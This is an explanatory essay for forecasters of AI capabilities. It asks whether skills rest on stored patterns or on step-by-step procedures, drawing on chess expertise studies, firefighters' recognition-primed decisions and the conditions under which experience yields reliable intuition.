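# Stored patterns and step-by-step reasoning in forecasts of AI capabilities

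## What it means for a skill to rest on stored patterns

Forecasters of AI capabilities try to predict what AI models will be able to do, and when. Their evidence comes mostly from tests, which contain only the kinds of task that their designers thought of. Forecasters therefore often have to predict how a model that does well on familiar tasks will do on unfamiliar ones, and how soon it will handle those too. The test score alone is not enough to predict this, because two models can reach the same score by different methods, and one method may work on a much wider range of unfamiliar tasks than the other.

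Since the 1940s, psychologists have found that human experts owe much of their skill to recognising kinds of situations they have met before, and less than one might think to working things out. Kaj Sotala drew on that research in 2017 to argue that AI could substantially outdo human experts. A forecaster can use it more narrowly, to ask what a skill consists of before guessing how widely it will apply.

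### Patterns and procedures

Most adults can remember that 7 × 8 is 56 without working it out, so they are relying on a stored pattern. They have no remembered answer for 482,913 × 715,268, so they have to follow a procedure such as long multiplication.

A stored pattern is a familiar configuration linked to a response or judgement, held in a person's long-term memory or in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A procedure is a sequence of explicit steps that gives the right result on any case of its kind, familiar or not.

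Stored patterns and step-by-step procedures fail in different ways. Someone who has learned only the times table up to ten answers quickly and almost perfectly within that range but can't work out 13 × 17. Long multiplication works for any pair of numbers, though it is slow and people make more mistakes as the numbers get longer. For a skill that rests on stored patterns, then, the forecaster needs to know what share of new cases match a pattern the model has already stored. If the skill rests on a procedure, the forecaster needs to know whether the model has all the steps and can carry out a long run of them without a mistake.

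A skill that rests on stored patterns may also improve more gradually than one that rests on step-by-step reasoning. A model can learn a few more patterns from each batch of examples. But a model that has learned only half of the procedure for long multiplication gets mostly wrong answers, so learning the last missing step could, at least in principle, raise its score a great deal at once.

### What chess masters see

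De Groot (1978) tested the common belief that chess masters win because they calculate further ahead. In experiments between 1938 and 1943, first published in Dutch in 1946 and later translated as *Thought and Choice in Chess*, he showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as if in a tournament. The players included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

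The best chess players did not calculate much deeper than weaker ones, though De Groot had expected them to. On one position he compared five grandmasters with five "experts", a class of strong players below master. The grandmasters considered 4.2 different first moves on average and the experts 3.4. Each player's longest line averaged 6.8 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. Yet four of the five grandmasters found moves that would almost certainly have won, and none of the experts did, because the grandmasters were looking at better moves from the start.

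To see how early the difference arises, de Groot showed players positions for two to fifteen seconds and asked them to reproduce the positions from memory. Euwe and de Groot, who took part as a weak master, each earned 93 percent of the possible points. A local champion of the expert class earned 68 percent, and a weaker club player earned 51 percent. Euwe saw one position with 22 pieces for five seconds. He placed every piece correctly and mentioned one move worth considering, which was the only winning move.

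De Groot's study is limited evidence about search because it used only ten players and one position. The weaker five were still good players, so comparing the two groups reveals little about beginners. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) repeated the thinking-aloud study with 22 players and two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the players below them, which qualifies the original result, but the data still supported de Groot's overall conclusion. Masters do calculate, and nearly seven half-moves is a fair amount of calculation, but it is a poor explanation of the gap between a very good player and a great one.

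### The 1973 experiment

De Groot believed that masters take in a position as a few large complexes rather than piece by piece, but he couldn't tell where one complex ended and the next began. Chase and Simon found a way to tell in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They studied only three players: a master, a Class A player (a good amateur) and a beginner.

In the copying task, a player looked at a position on one board and rebuilt it on a second board beside it, glancing back as often as he liked. Chase and Simon assumed that a player would pick up one group of pieces per glance, and they timed every placement from videotape. Players seldom paused more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance, but the pause averaged about three seconds when they looked back between pieces. A pause of more than two seconds therefore seemed to mark the boundary between groups.

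In the recall task, the player saw the position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. There were no glances to count, so Chase and Simon carried over the two-second rule. Pieces placed in quick succession defended one another, stood on adjacent squares, or shared a colour and type far more often than chance would predict. Between pieces separated by a long pause, these relations were close to chance level. The timing rule does not guarantee this difference, which is the best reason to believe that the pauses mark real boundaries.

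After one five-second look, the three players did as follows.

| | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces right, middle game (24–26 on the board) | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Pieces right, endgame (12–15 on the board) | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Pieces in the first group recalled, middle game | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Groups recalled, middle game | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

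Chase and Simon then placed the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. A generally better memory would have helped the master on both kinds of board, so his advantage came from his memory for the arrangements that chess games produce.

Those arrangements were mostly small and ordinary. More than three quarters of the master's groups were pawn chains, castled kings (a king tucked away behind its pawns) or clusters of pieces of one colour. He recognised the actual game in four of nine extra positions, but this hardly helped. He got 83 percent of the pieces right in those games and 79 percent in the others. This is perhaps the most useful detail in the study for a forecaster, because it illustrates how stored patterns can be useful beyond the games they were learned from. Small patterns recur in games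 that the player has never seen.

Two of the results have needed more work. Chase and Simon expected stronger players to recall larger groups but the same number of them, but the master also recalled more groups. Masters also turned out to have a small advantage on random boards, which most single experiments had been too small to detect. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports a review of about a dozen experiments in which masters placed 5.5 pieces on random boards and the weakest players 2.6. This advantage fits the theory quite well, because a player with a very large store of patterns will occasionally find a familiar group among randomly placed pieces.

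### Chunks and templates

Psychologists use the word "chunk" for a group of items that a person recognises as one unit, such as a castled king with its pawns. Chess masters, like everyone else, can hold only a handful of units in short-term memory, but a unit can be a single pawn or a whole corner of the board. In Chase and Simon's theory, recognising a chunk also brings a possible move to mind, which is why a master can "see" a good move before calculating anything. A common estimate is that a master needs 50,000 chunks. Other researchers have found the same memory advantage for meaningful material among experts in Go, bridge, music, electronics, programming and basketball.

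Chunks alone do not explain everything masters can do. In 1976 Neil Charness made players wait thirty seconds between seeing a position and rebuilding it, and gave some of them other work to do in between. If the chunks had been held only in short-term memory, the other work should have pushed them out, but recall dropped by only 6 to 8 percent. In later experiments, masters saw several boards in a row, for five seconds each, and could still rebuild four or five of them reasonably well.

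Gobet and Simon proposed templates to account for this. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots that a player fills with the details of the current position. The core might be the pawns and pieces that nearly always stand in the same place in a certain opening, and one slot might hold the square to which a bishop has moved. Filling a slot takes a second or less, compared with roughly eight seconds to learn a new chunk. A template also gives the player access to general knowledge about positions of that type, including the usual plans. Unlike a fixed pattern, it can be used in a position whose details are new, as long as the core is familiar.

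Gobet, who has a stake in the template theory, judges it the best of four rival theories. The psychologist Dennis Holding rejected chunks altogether and held that masters search more and better, helped by general knowledge stored largely in words. His view has difficulty explaining how quickly masters take in a position. Masters who saw a full board for one second still placed about 70 percent of the pieces, and one second leaves very little time to put anything into words.

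### From recognition to decision

Rebuilding a board differs from deciding what to do, and the best-known account of how recognition leads to a decision comes from firefighting. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers had expected to hear how the officers weighed one option against another, but the officers mostly said they had not compared options at all, and many did not feel they had made decisions. Of the 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently, the researchers classed 127 as recognition.

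The model that came out of this is the recognition-primed decision. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, sets out its steps, which run roughly like this:

1. The expert sizes up the situation and recognises it as one of a familiar kind. With that come expectations about what will happen next, a sense of which cues matter and which goals are realistic, and a usual response.
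2. If something does not fit, the expert stops to work out what is going on, often by building a story that would explain the evidence.
3. The expert takes the response that came to mind first and imagines carrying it out in this particular situation.
4. If the imagined result is good enough, the expert acts. If it shows a flaw, the expert repairs the plan, or drops it and goes on to the next most typical response.

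One officer had to rescue a barely conscious woman who was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign on an overpass. He first thought of the standard harness, but it straps on from the front, and he saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. A second standard strap had the same fault, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind, and ordered it. He had considered these options one at a time, in less than a minute. The belt was made for a firefighter in a heavy coat, and the woman slipped out of it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only later that an ordinary rope would have worked better.

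The interviews have weaknesses. Officers described their own thinking from memory, in some cases years after the event, and Klein and colleagues did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision alike. A test with 16 skilled chess players avoids the reliance on memory, because it recorded their ideas as they had them. Klein and three co-workers gave the players four difficult positions and noted the first move each one mentioned. A panel of grandmasters had awarded points to 41 of these 64 first moves, or about two in three. Random picks would have earned points about one time in six, since only 20 of the 124 legal moves had any. Still, about a third of the players' first moves earned no points, so experts have many poor ideas to reject when they imagine the result.

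### How far a neural network is like this

A neural network that has learned from examples resembles an expert's memory in some respects. Training runs many examples through the network and adjusts its weights until its outputs fit them. Afterwards, the network can respond suitably to similar inputs in one quick pass. But unlike the early computer models of chess memory, which looked up configurations in an index, a network has no separate list of patterns. The same weights help produce its responses to very different inputs, so nobody can count the chunks in it. Human figures, such as eight seconds to learn a chunk, do not apply to networks either. More important for a forecaster, training on examples can also leave a network with a general rule. A network that has seen enough sums may learn to carry out addition, and it will then get sums right that were not in its training data. A forecaster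 therefore cannot tell whether a model has stored patterns or a procedure just from knowing that it learned from examples.

### Most skills mix the two

Skills range from recalling stored patterns to following procedures, and a skill can combine the two. Long multiplication of two six-digit numbers is as pure a procedure as most people know, yet it uses thirty-six single-digit products that the person has memorized. In chess, recognition first supplies a few promising moves, which the player then checks by look-ahead search, working out what follows from possible actions before choosing one. Step 3 of Klein's model is a short search of this kind.

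Following even a simple rule can require recognition. To apply the rule "If the firefighters are in danger, get them out," an officer must be able to recognize danger, for example by knowing from the feel of a roof underfoot that it is about to give way. Klein and colleagues tried to count rule-following separately from recognition but gave up because they found no rule that a complete novice could safely have applied.

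Where a task falls on the range also depends on who does it and how familiar the case is. One incident in the fire study, a blaze at an oil pumping station, lasted nearly a week and was unlike anything the local officers had seen. They made 10 of their 22 decisions by recognition, and in the other 12 they compared options or had to invent one. In all the other incidents, recognition accounted for 117 of 134 decisions. Unfamiliarity is the obvious explanation for the difference but not the only one, since these officers also had hours to think and usually decided in groups. According to Klein, the conditions that favour comparing options include ample time, inexperience, a need to justify the choice to others and problems that take heavy computation.

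Practice also shifts a skill from step-by-step reasoning toward stored patterns. Chase and Simon thought that much of what a chess master now sees at a glance had once been slow, conscious reasoning. So evidence that people work through a task step by step describes people at their present level of practice. After ten more years, the same people may do the task by recognition, and a model trained on far more cases than any of them may already do it that way.

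## Finding out how human experts do the task

Asking experts whether they recognise or calculate seldom settles the question, because recognition happens too fast for them to observe. Researchers have mostly used three other methods: reducing the time experts have to think, recording them as they think aloud, and interviewing them about particular incidents. They have studied chess players especially closely but still disagree about what the results mean. Forecasters will have the same problems interpreting results in other fields.

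### Cutting the thinking time

Recognition takes a second or two, while look-ahead search can take minutes. A tight time limit should therefore prevent most of the search but leave recognition mostly intact. If experts do nearly as well with little time, most of their skill probably comes from recognition.

Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared moves from speed chess with moves from games at normal speed and found only a small loss of quality. But two grandmasters judged the moves, and their judgments did not distinguish masters from class B players (ordinary club players) even at normal speed. Such judgments could easily miss the effect of a fast clock too.

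In *The Roles of recognition processes and look-ahead search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) used match results instead. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, sometimes played a national team of four to eight players at once, which left him far less time per move than in a tournament game. Gobet and Simon expressed his results as Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength on which a 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one. A good club player is rated about 1600, a master 2200 and a world championship contender 2800. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet later added four more matches and put Kasparov's median performance at 2682. The middle half of his results spanned about 200 points, so the median is a rough estimate, but it is far above master level.

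Chabris and Hearst (2003) wanted a more objective measure and more players. They studied games from six years of the Monaco tournament, where top grandmasters played rapid games at under 30 seconds a move and "blindfold" games at about the same speed, without seeing the position. They compared these with classical games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. They checked the moves with a chess program and generally counted a blunder when a move was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. Chabris and Hearst called the decline in quality from classical to rapid play substantial and concluded that search matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed.

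Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. The players had less than a sixth of the usual time, yet their blunders rose by only 36.5 percent. He argued that if search were the key to their skill, such a large cut in time should have increased their blunders far more.

Neither reading is reliable. The rapid games averaged 49 moves a side, so the increase comes to about one extra blunder every five or six games. A 1.5-pawn error is usually enough to lose, so this is a serious decline for a grandmaster, even though the percentage looks small. Gobet also overestimates the effect of a sixfold cut in thinking time. Even a player who relied only on calculation would keep most of his search depth. If he considers three moves at each turn, the number of positions triples with every further half-move, so with a sixth of the time he loses only about 1.6 half-moves of depth. If he considers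 six moves at each turn, he loses just one.

As Gobet pointed out, knowing the blunder rate of weaker players at normal speed would settle the matter. If players rated 100 points lower made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, the lost time would be equivalent to a 100-point drop in rating, which is small. If the players who matched that rate were 600 points weaker, the drop would be most of the gap between a world champion and a master.

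Even with that rate, blunder counts are a crude measure. Top players lose more often through an accumulation of small errors than through one large one, and a player who gives away half a pawn on each of four moves has a blunder count of zero. The count also depends on the chess program used to identify blunders. *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) reanalysed the same Monaco games with a stronger program, which flagged more blunders, and then did the same for later tournaments.

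| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Classical | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chabris and Hearst, Monaco 1993–1998 | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| Jeremic and colleagues, same Monaco games | – | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| Jeremic and colleagues, Monaco 2002–2007 | – | 5.84 | 8.42 |

The 5.84 can be compared with the 7.21 but not with the 5.02, which comes from a different program. Jeremic and colleagues think the fall from 7.21 to 5.84 is mainly due to practice, because the World Chess Federation shortened most tournament games from 2000 and players had to get used to deciding faster. The later players also had higher ratings, which may account for some of the fall. If practice is the main reason, a test that suddenly limits experts' time will overstate how much they need it.

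### What the lost time is worth

Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, gives something close to the missing rate. His statistical model compares players' moves with a chess engine's evaluations of all the legal moves and works out which rating usually goes with play of that quality, so small errors count too. Each player has about 150 minutes for sixty moves in a standard game and 25 minutes in a rapid game. This cut, again sixfold, lowers the quality of play by 240 rating points. Blitz, which allows five minutes, lowers it by 575. Both figures have a margin of about 25 points.

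A deficit of 240 points means odds of about four to one against, so Chabris and Hearst were right to call the loss substantial. Gobet was also right that most of a world-class player's advantage over a master remains at 25 seconds a move. If the average loss also applies to the best players, a world-class player at that speed still plays some 360 points above a master who has hours for the game. With five seconds a move, he plays about as well as that master.

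The method doesn't isolate search perfectly. Extra time lets a player recognise more patterns as well as look further ahead, so part of the 240-point drop may come from recognising fewer patterns. But players can still search a little in 25 seconds, so search may contribute more than 240 points in total.

Researchers also disagree about whether time pressure hurts strong or weak players more. If strong players relied more on recognition than weak ones do, shorter games should hurt them less, and ratings should predict results at least as well as in longer games. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas, 2007) found that ratings predicted results less well as players had less time, which suggests that strong players need slow thinking too. Some of this effect may be luck, since hurried games contain more accidents.

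Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, got a different result by holding the position constant. They picked two positions that had come up thousands of times in online games with time limits from one to fifteen minutes. In one, a chess engine picks the same move whether it looks one half-move ahead or fifteen. In the other, the deeper search finds a better move, which raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Extra time improved people's moves only in the second position, where looking further ahead changes the best move, and even there the gain soon levelled off. Weaker players gained a great deal from the extra time, while stronger players already moved quite well at the one-minute limit. Two positions are a small sample, but *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) reports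 a similar pattern. Less skilled players had more trouble with tactical positions, where the short-term consequences matter, than with strategic ones, especially when they had to hurry.

All of this concerns imposed time limits. The time people choose to take is much less informative and can mislead badly. Regan looked at players rated 2000 to 2200 in a 2024 seniors' championship. On moves that took them ten seconds or less, they played at a level of 3235, better than any human. On moves that took five to ten minutes, they played at 1460. This was because they moved fast when the move was obvious and slowly when they were in trouble, not because long thought made them worse. When they were forced to hurry, with three minutes or less on the clock, their level was only about 1540, though with a margin of 280 points.

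Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) found the same pattern among professionals. According to Silicon Canals, they studied about 3,600 games by players with ratings of at least 2500 and left out each player's first 15 moves, which often come from memory. Faster moves were better on average, and Neuroscience News reports that this held after they adjusted for time pressure and the complexity of the position. These adjustments can't capture whether a player knows a particular kind of position. If such knowledge makes the fast moves good, the result is evidence for recognition, but not evidence that the same player would have done better by thinking less.

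### Recording experts who think aloud

De Groot's grandmasters searched about as deep as his weaker players, but he studied very few of either. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave one of de Groot's positions to 48 Swiss players, twelve in each of four skill classes. They had up to half an hour to choose a move while thinking aloud. Gobet predicted beforehand that if skill is mainly search, stronger players should examine more positions and look deeper. If it is mainly recognition, they should consider fewer first moves, stay with a promising move instead of switching between moves, and need less time to understand the position.

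| Average per player | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions examined | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Average depth in half-moves | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Minutes of orientation before calculating | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The results matched the recognition theory's predictions, though nearly all the reliable differences were between masters and one or both of the two weakest classes. The search theory's predictions did less well. The differences in the number of positions examined could be due to chance, but average depth rose with skill, by about 0.6 half-moves for every 200 rating points. The deepest line, 23 half-moves, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that he couldn't judge the positions he was reaching and so continued until he reached a very simple endgame.

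The figures for depth allow a rough check on the dispute about time pressure. If skill depended only on depth, looking 1 to 1.6 fewer half-moves ahead would mean a loss of roughly 330 to 540 points. Regan measured a loss of 240 points for the same cut in time. The calculation depends on a guess about how many moves players consider at each turn, but it suggests that depth is only part of skill.

Thinking aloud reveals search much better than it reveals recognition. A player can report the moves he imagines, but a familiar pattern may only make one move look right. Gobet had no direct measure of recognition, so he estimated what remained after accounting for search. Players' ratings explained 29 percent of the variation in the quality of their chosen moves, and still explained nearly 18 percent after he removed the effects of search depth and the number of positions considered. Recognition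 could explain this remaining effect, but so could a better ability to judge the positions at the end of a line.

The choice of experts also matters. Pertti Saariluoma gave chess players tactical positions with a ten-minute limit. Masters rated around 2200 examined 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined only 23 and looked less far ahead. Two players are weak evidence, but if players below the top level do calculate the most, a forecaster who studies only moderately good experts will overestimate how much calculation the task needs.

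### Holding's theory and the SEARCH model

Dennis Holding rejected the chunk theory and called his rival theory SEEK, for search, evaluation and knowledge. By evaluation he meant judging the positions that a search reaches, which he thought strong players do better. His best evidence comes from a 1982 experiment he ran with Robert Reynolds, which used boards with randomly placed pieces, where familiar patterns were scarce. Stronger players remembered these boards no better than weaker players did, but they still found better moves.

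Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, answered that players recognise patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one on the board. A random position may lead to familiar patterns a few moves into the search, which a memory test on the starting position would not detect. Chase and Simon had already described recognition this way in 1973, so the idea predates the objection. However, it makes the theory harder to refute, because any good search could be attributed to patterns the player met along the way.

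Gobet and Simon also conceded to Holding that masters store positions in long-term memory faster than the original theory allowed, and that their chunks are larger than Chase and Simon had estimated. In a repeat of the 1973 experiment on a computer, where hand size no longer limited how many pieces a player could pick up together, the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to seventeen pieces. Gobet and Simon's main criticism of SEEK was that Holding never explained how a master finds the few lines worth searching. SEEK does lack this explanation, which matters most for explaining the finding that masters get good moves from searching about the same number of positions as weaker players.

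Gobet's own answer was SEARCH, a computer model that combines recognition and look-ahead. Chunks and templates suggest a move, the program plays it in a simulated "mind's eye" with somewhat fuzzy images, and the new position calls up further chunks and templates. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, Gobet (1997) adds that templates allow a more abstract search, from one type of position to another instead of move by move. In a version with 150,000 chunks, meant to approximate a grandmaster, 62 percent of the moves came from templates, 23 percent from chunks and 15 percent from heuristics, or rules of thumb.

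The 85 percent figure describes a program, so it doesn't prove that a grandmaster's skill is 85 percent recognition. It also measures only where the moves in a search come from, which doesn't show how much worse the program would play if it never looked ahead.

SEARCH offers a good explanation of why how far ahead players look varies so little with skill. Stored patterns make it easier to look further, because moves come to mind without effort, but they also make looking further less necessary, because a player who recognises a position as won can stop there. A forecaster therefore can't judge how much an expert depends on calculation from how much the expert calculates.

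### How early recognition matters

Most of this research concerns people with years of practice, who might have begun by calculating. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues of 51 university students with 6 to 24 months of basic training. The students saw 40 positions for five seconds each, half from games between strong players and half random, and rebuilt each one on an electronic board. They also took tests of planning, mental flexibility, visual working memory and mental rotation.

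Even these beginners placed more pieces correctly on the real boards. Their accuracy on those boards was the best predictor of their playing strength, explaining 35 percent of the differences in strength between players. Planning time on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with stacked discs, did not predict strength. Working memory correlated with strength but did not reliably improve the prediction once the other measures were included.

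The result suggests that patterns matter early, but it is weaker evidence against calculation than it looks. Moving discs between pegs is a different skill from working out an exchange of pieces, and the researchers did not measure how far ahead the students looked in chess. Students who had played more may have become better at both remembering boards and calculating. The ratings were estimates from a ten-puzzle test.

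Rebuilding a board is also different from judging it. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) asked 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class players, to evaluate positions after a short look. The stronger players judged the positions better, so quick recognition gives experts an opinion about a position as well as a memory of it.

### Interviewing experts about real incidents

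In most fields, researchers can't time experts on a standard problem. A fire officer's decisions, for example, depend on smoke, heat and a crew in danger, and a laboratory would remove much of what the officer recognises. Klein and colleagues instead interviewed fire officers, taking each one through an unusual incident one decision at a time. They classed about four in five decisions as recognition, and found signs that an officer had compared options side by side at fewer than 12 percent of the decision points.

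This finding is more convincing because the fires were unusual, which should have given officers more reason to stop and compare plans. But urgency discouraged comparison, and the same officer might compare several plans at his desk. The study is therefore better evidence of how officers decide at fires than of everything they can do.

The central finding is the one that depends most on the officers' memories. Colleagues or radio records could confirm what an officer ordered and when, but only he could say that he had thought of no other option. Someone who weighs two plans for a few seconds may later remember only the one he used. An officer who acted on recognition may make the opposite mistake, supplying reasons afterwards because an interviewer asked for them. A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by asking about recent cases and then giving similar cases to other experts, some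 of them with a time limit.

### Signs of a misclassified task

A forecaster who has classed a task as mainly recognition has the clearest reason to reconsider if a time limit reduces experts to the level of much weaker performers. In chess, cutting thinking time sixfold lowers performance by 240 rating points, which still leaves the best players far ahead of ordinary masters. If the same cut erased the experts' lead in another field, that would suggest the task depends on calculation. It would also suggest calculation if experts kept improving with every extra hour, or if they made more errors as the number of steps in a problem grew, even when every part was familiar.

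Three signs suggest that experts rely on stored patterns in a task classed as calculation. First, they may give nearly the same answers after ten seconds as after an hour. Second, they may prefer a familiar solution to a better one. When Saariluoma showed chess players positions with two ways to force checkmate, masters usually chose the familiar way even though it was longer. Someone who was purely calculating would have had little reason to do so. Third, their lead over novices may disappear when the material loses its usual arrangement. In Chase and Simon's study, the master lost his advantage in remembering positions when the pieces were placed at random.

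Sometimes the methods contradict each other. Experts may say in interviews that they just see the answer, yet do badly when they have to hurry. They may be calculating without noticing it, or the forecaster may have grouped several tasks under one name. For example, "choosing a chess move" includes both positions where looking ahead changes which move seems best and positions where it doesn't. Sorting cases by whether extra time improves the answer will often separate the tasks, and each then needs its own forecast.

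## Judging whether a field can be learned from examples, and how many it takes

Years of experience teach some experts reliable patterns but make others confident without making them accurate. When experts do a task mainly by recognition, a forecaster therefore has to check whether the patterns they recognise predict anything. If they do, the number of patterns roughly indicates how much a model has to learn, and coverage, the share of new cases that match a stored pattern, indicates how often the model will face something unfamiliar.

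### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman built his career on experiments in which people's intuitive judgments went wrong. Klein built his on professionals whose intuition served them well, such as the fire officers he interviewed. When they compared their evidence they expected to disagree, but mostly they didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article, named two conditions for skilled intuition:

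1. The field must offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what will happen or which action will work.
2. People must have enough opportunity to learn those cues.

Firefighting and newborn care are fields of high validity. A burning building very likely gives some sign before it collapses, and a newborn very likely shows small changes before an infection becomes obvious. Share trading has low validity, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. A field can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the game is regular enough that players can learn to recognise favourable bets.

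Either condition can fail while the other holds. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a fire in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has unexpected damage. The building may well show signs before it collapses, but firefighters have had no chance to learn them. In their view, long-term political forecasting fails the validity condition. Philip Tetlock spent some fifteen years collecting experts' forecasts and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, which goes further than Tetlock's result. His result shows that these experts had learned nothing useful from their experience, but leaves open whether another method could do better.

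Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that teach people the wrong lesson "wicked". His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. Many of the patients did fall ill, because he had infected them. He had plenty of practice and clear feedback, but these made him more confident in a worthless skill.

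Even good conditions for learning don't guarantee skill. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, yet they often gave too much weight to a player's appearance and overlooked things that mattered more. A forecaster also can't judge experts' skill by how confident they are. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt that he understood each candidate.

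### Which professions meet the conditions

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on how well experienced professionals perform. Kahneman and Klein summarise his results as follows.

| Experts performed well | Good at some tasks, poor at others | Experts performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |

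Shanteau looked for features of the tasks that would explain the difference. Experts did better where outcomes were predictable, where they had a lot of experience and good feedback, and where the thing they were judging didn't change as they judged it. These features tend to occur together, so the comparison can't show how much each one matters. A grain inspector, for example, has a predictable material, thousands of samples and a laboratory test to check against, while a personnel selector has none of these. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, which is one reason the features occur together.

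The middle column is the most useful one for a forecaster. Auditors may judge "hard" data such as unpaid invoices well but do much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein believe that most professions are mixed in this way, so a forecaster should ask about validity and feedback for each task separately, because a claim such as "medicine can be learned from examples" is too broad to be right or wrong.

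### What changes when the learner is a model

Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, so applying their conditions to AI models takes some inference. The need for valid cues clearly carries over, because no learner can predict an outcome from information unrelated to it, however much data it has. But validity depends on which cues the learner has and what it can do with them, so poor human performance is weak evidence that a field has no valid cues.

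The oldest evidence for this comes from a profession in the right-hand column. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the clinicians' information but were more accurate in almost every study, which means the clinicians had useful cues and used them badly.

A later experiment by Lewis Goldberg helps explain why. He had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test, and fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, a formula almost always did better than the clinician it imitated, probably because people judge the same case differently on different days and a formula doesn't. A model trained only on experts' judgments could therefore outperform those experts by leaving out their random errors,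 though it would still repeat any error that they all make in the same direction.

A forecaster can test the validity of a field in much the same way, using past cases with known outcomes. The forecaster fits a simple formula to half of the cases and checks whether it predicts the other half better than always guessing the most common outcome. If it does, the field is at least that predictable. If it doesn't, the field may still be predictable with a better model or better cues.

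Models have much more opportunity to learn than people do. A nurse learns from the patients on her own ward over one career, while a model can learn from the records of thousands of wards. In chess, a program can also play against itself as often as its owners can afford, and the rules determine the result of every game. Simulation could even help with the damaged skyscraper, but if the people who wrote the simulation were wrong about how such a building behaves, the model would learn their mistakes.

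Records have gaps that more data of the same kind won't fill. Admissions officers know how the students they accepted turned out, but neither they nor their files have any information on how the rejected students would have done. The typhoid doctor's notes would have been worse than useless, because a model trained on them would have learned that his hunches were excellent.

Some cues never get into the records. In a 1993 study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could recognise babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers took them through particular cases and identified the cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A model trained on that literature would have missed the first group and might have taken the second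 as evidence against infection. A model with continuous measurements from the babies might have found some of these cues, and possibly others that the nurses had missed, but only if the instruments recorded them. The forecaster should therefore ask what experts see, hear and feel that nobody writes down, such as how a roof feels under a fire officer's feet.

### How many patterns a master has

If a field passes these tests, the number of patterns an expert has stored is a first guess at how much there is to learn. Chess is almost the only field where researchers have tried to measure that number, and the common estimate of 50,000 chunks comes from a computer program.

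Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote MAPP, short for Memory-Aided Pattern Perceiver, in 1973 to simulate Chase and Simon's recall task. MAPP first learned a large set of small configurations of pieces. It stored them in a discrimination net, a branching series of tests that works rather like a key for identifying plants. The Chessprogramming wiki's *MAPP* page describes what the program then did with a new position:

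1. It scanned the board and picked out a piece that stood out.
2. It sorted the pieces around that one through the net. If they formed a familiar chunk, it put a symbol for the chunk into short-term memory.
3. It repeated this with other pieces until none stood out or it held seven symbols.
4. It decoded the symbols into pieces and squares, and rebuilt the position from them.

With only seven symbols, the program needs chunks of about three pieces to put back more than twenty pieces, as a master can. There are far more possible groups of three than single pieces, so the program must have very many patterns stored before it can regularly find seven good ones on a new board.

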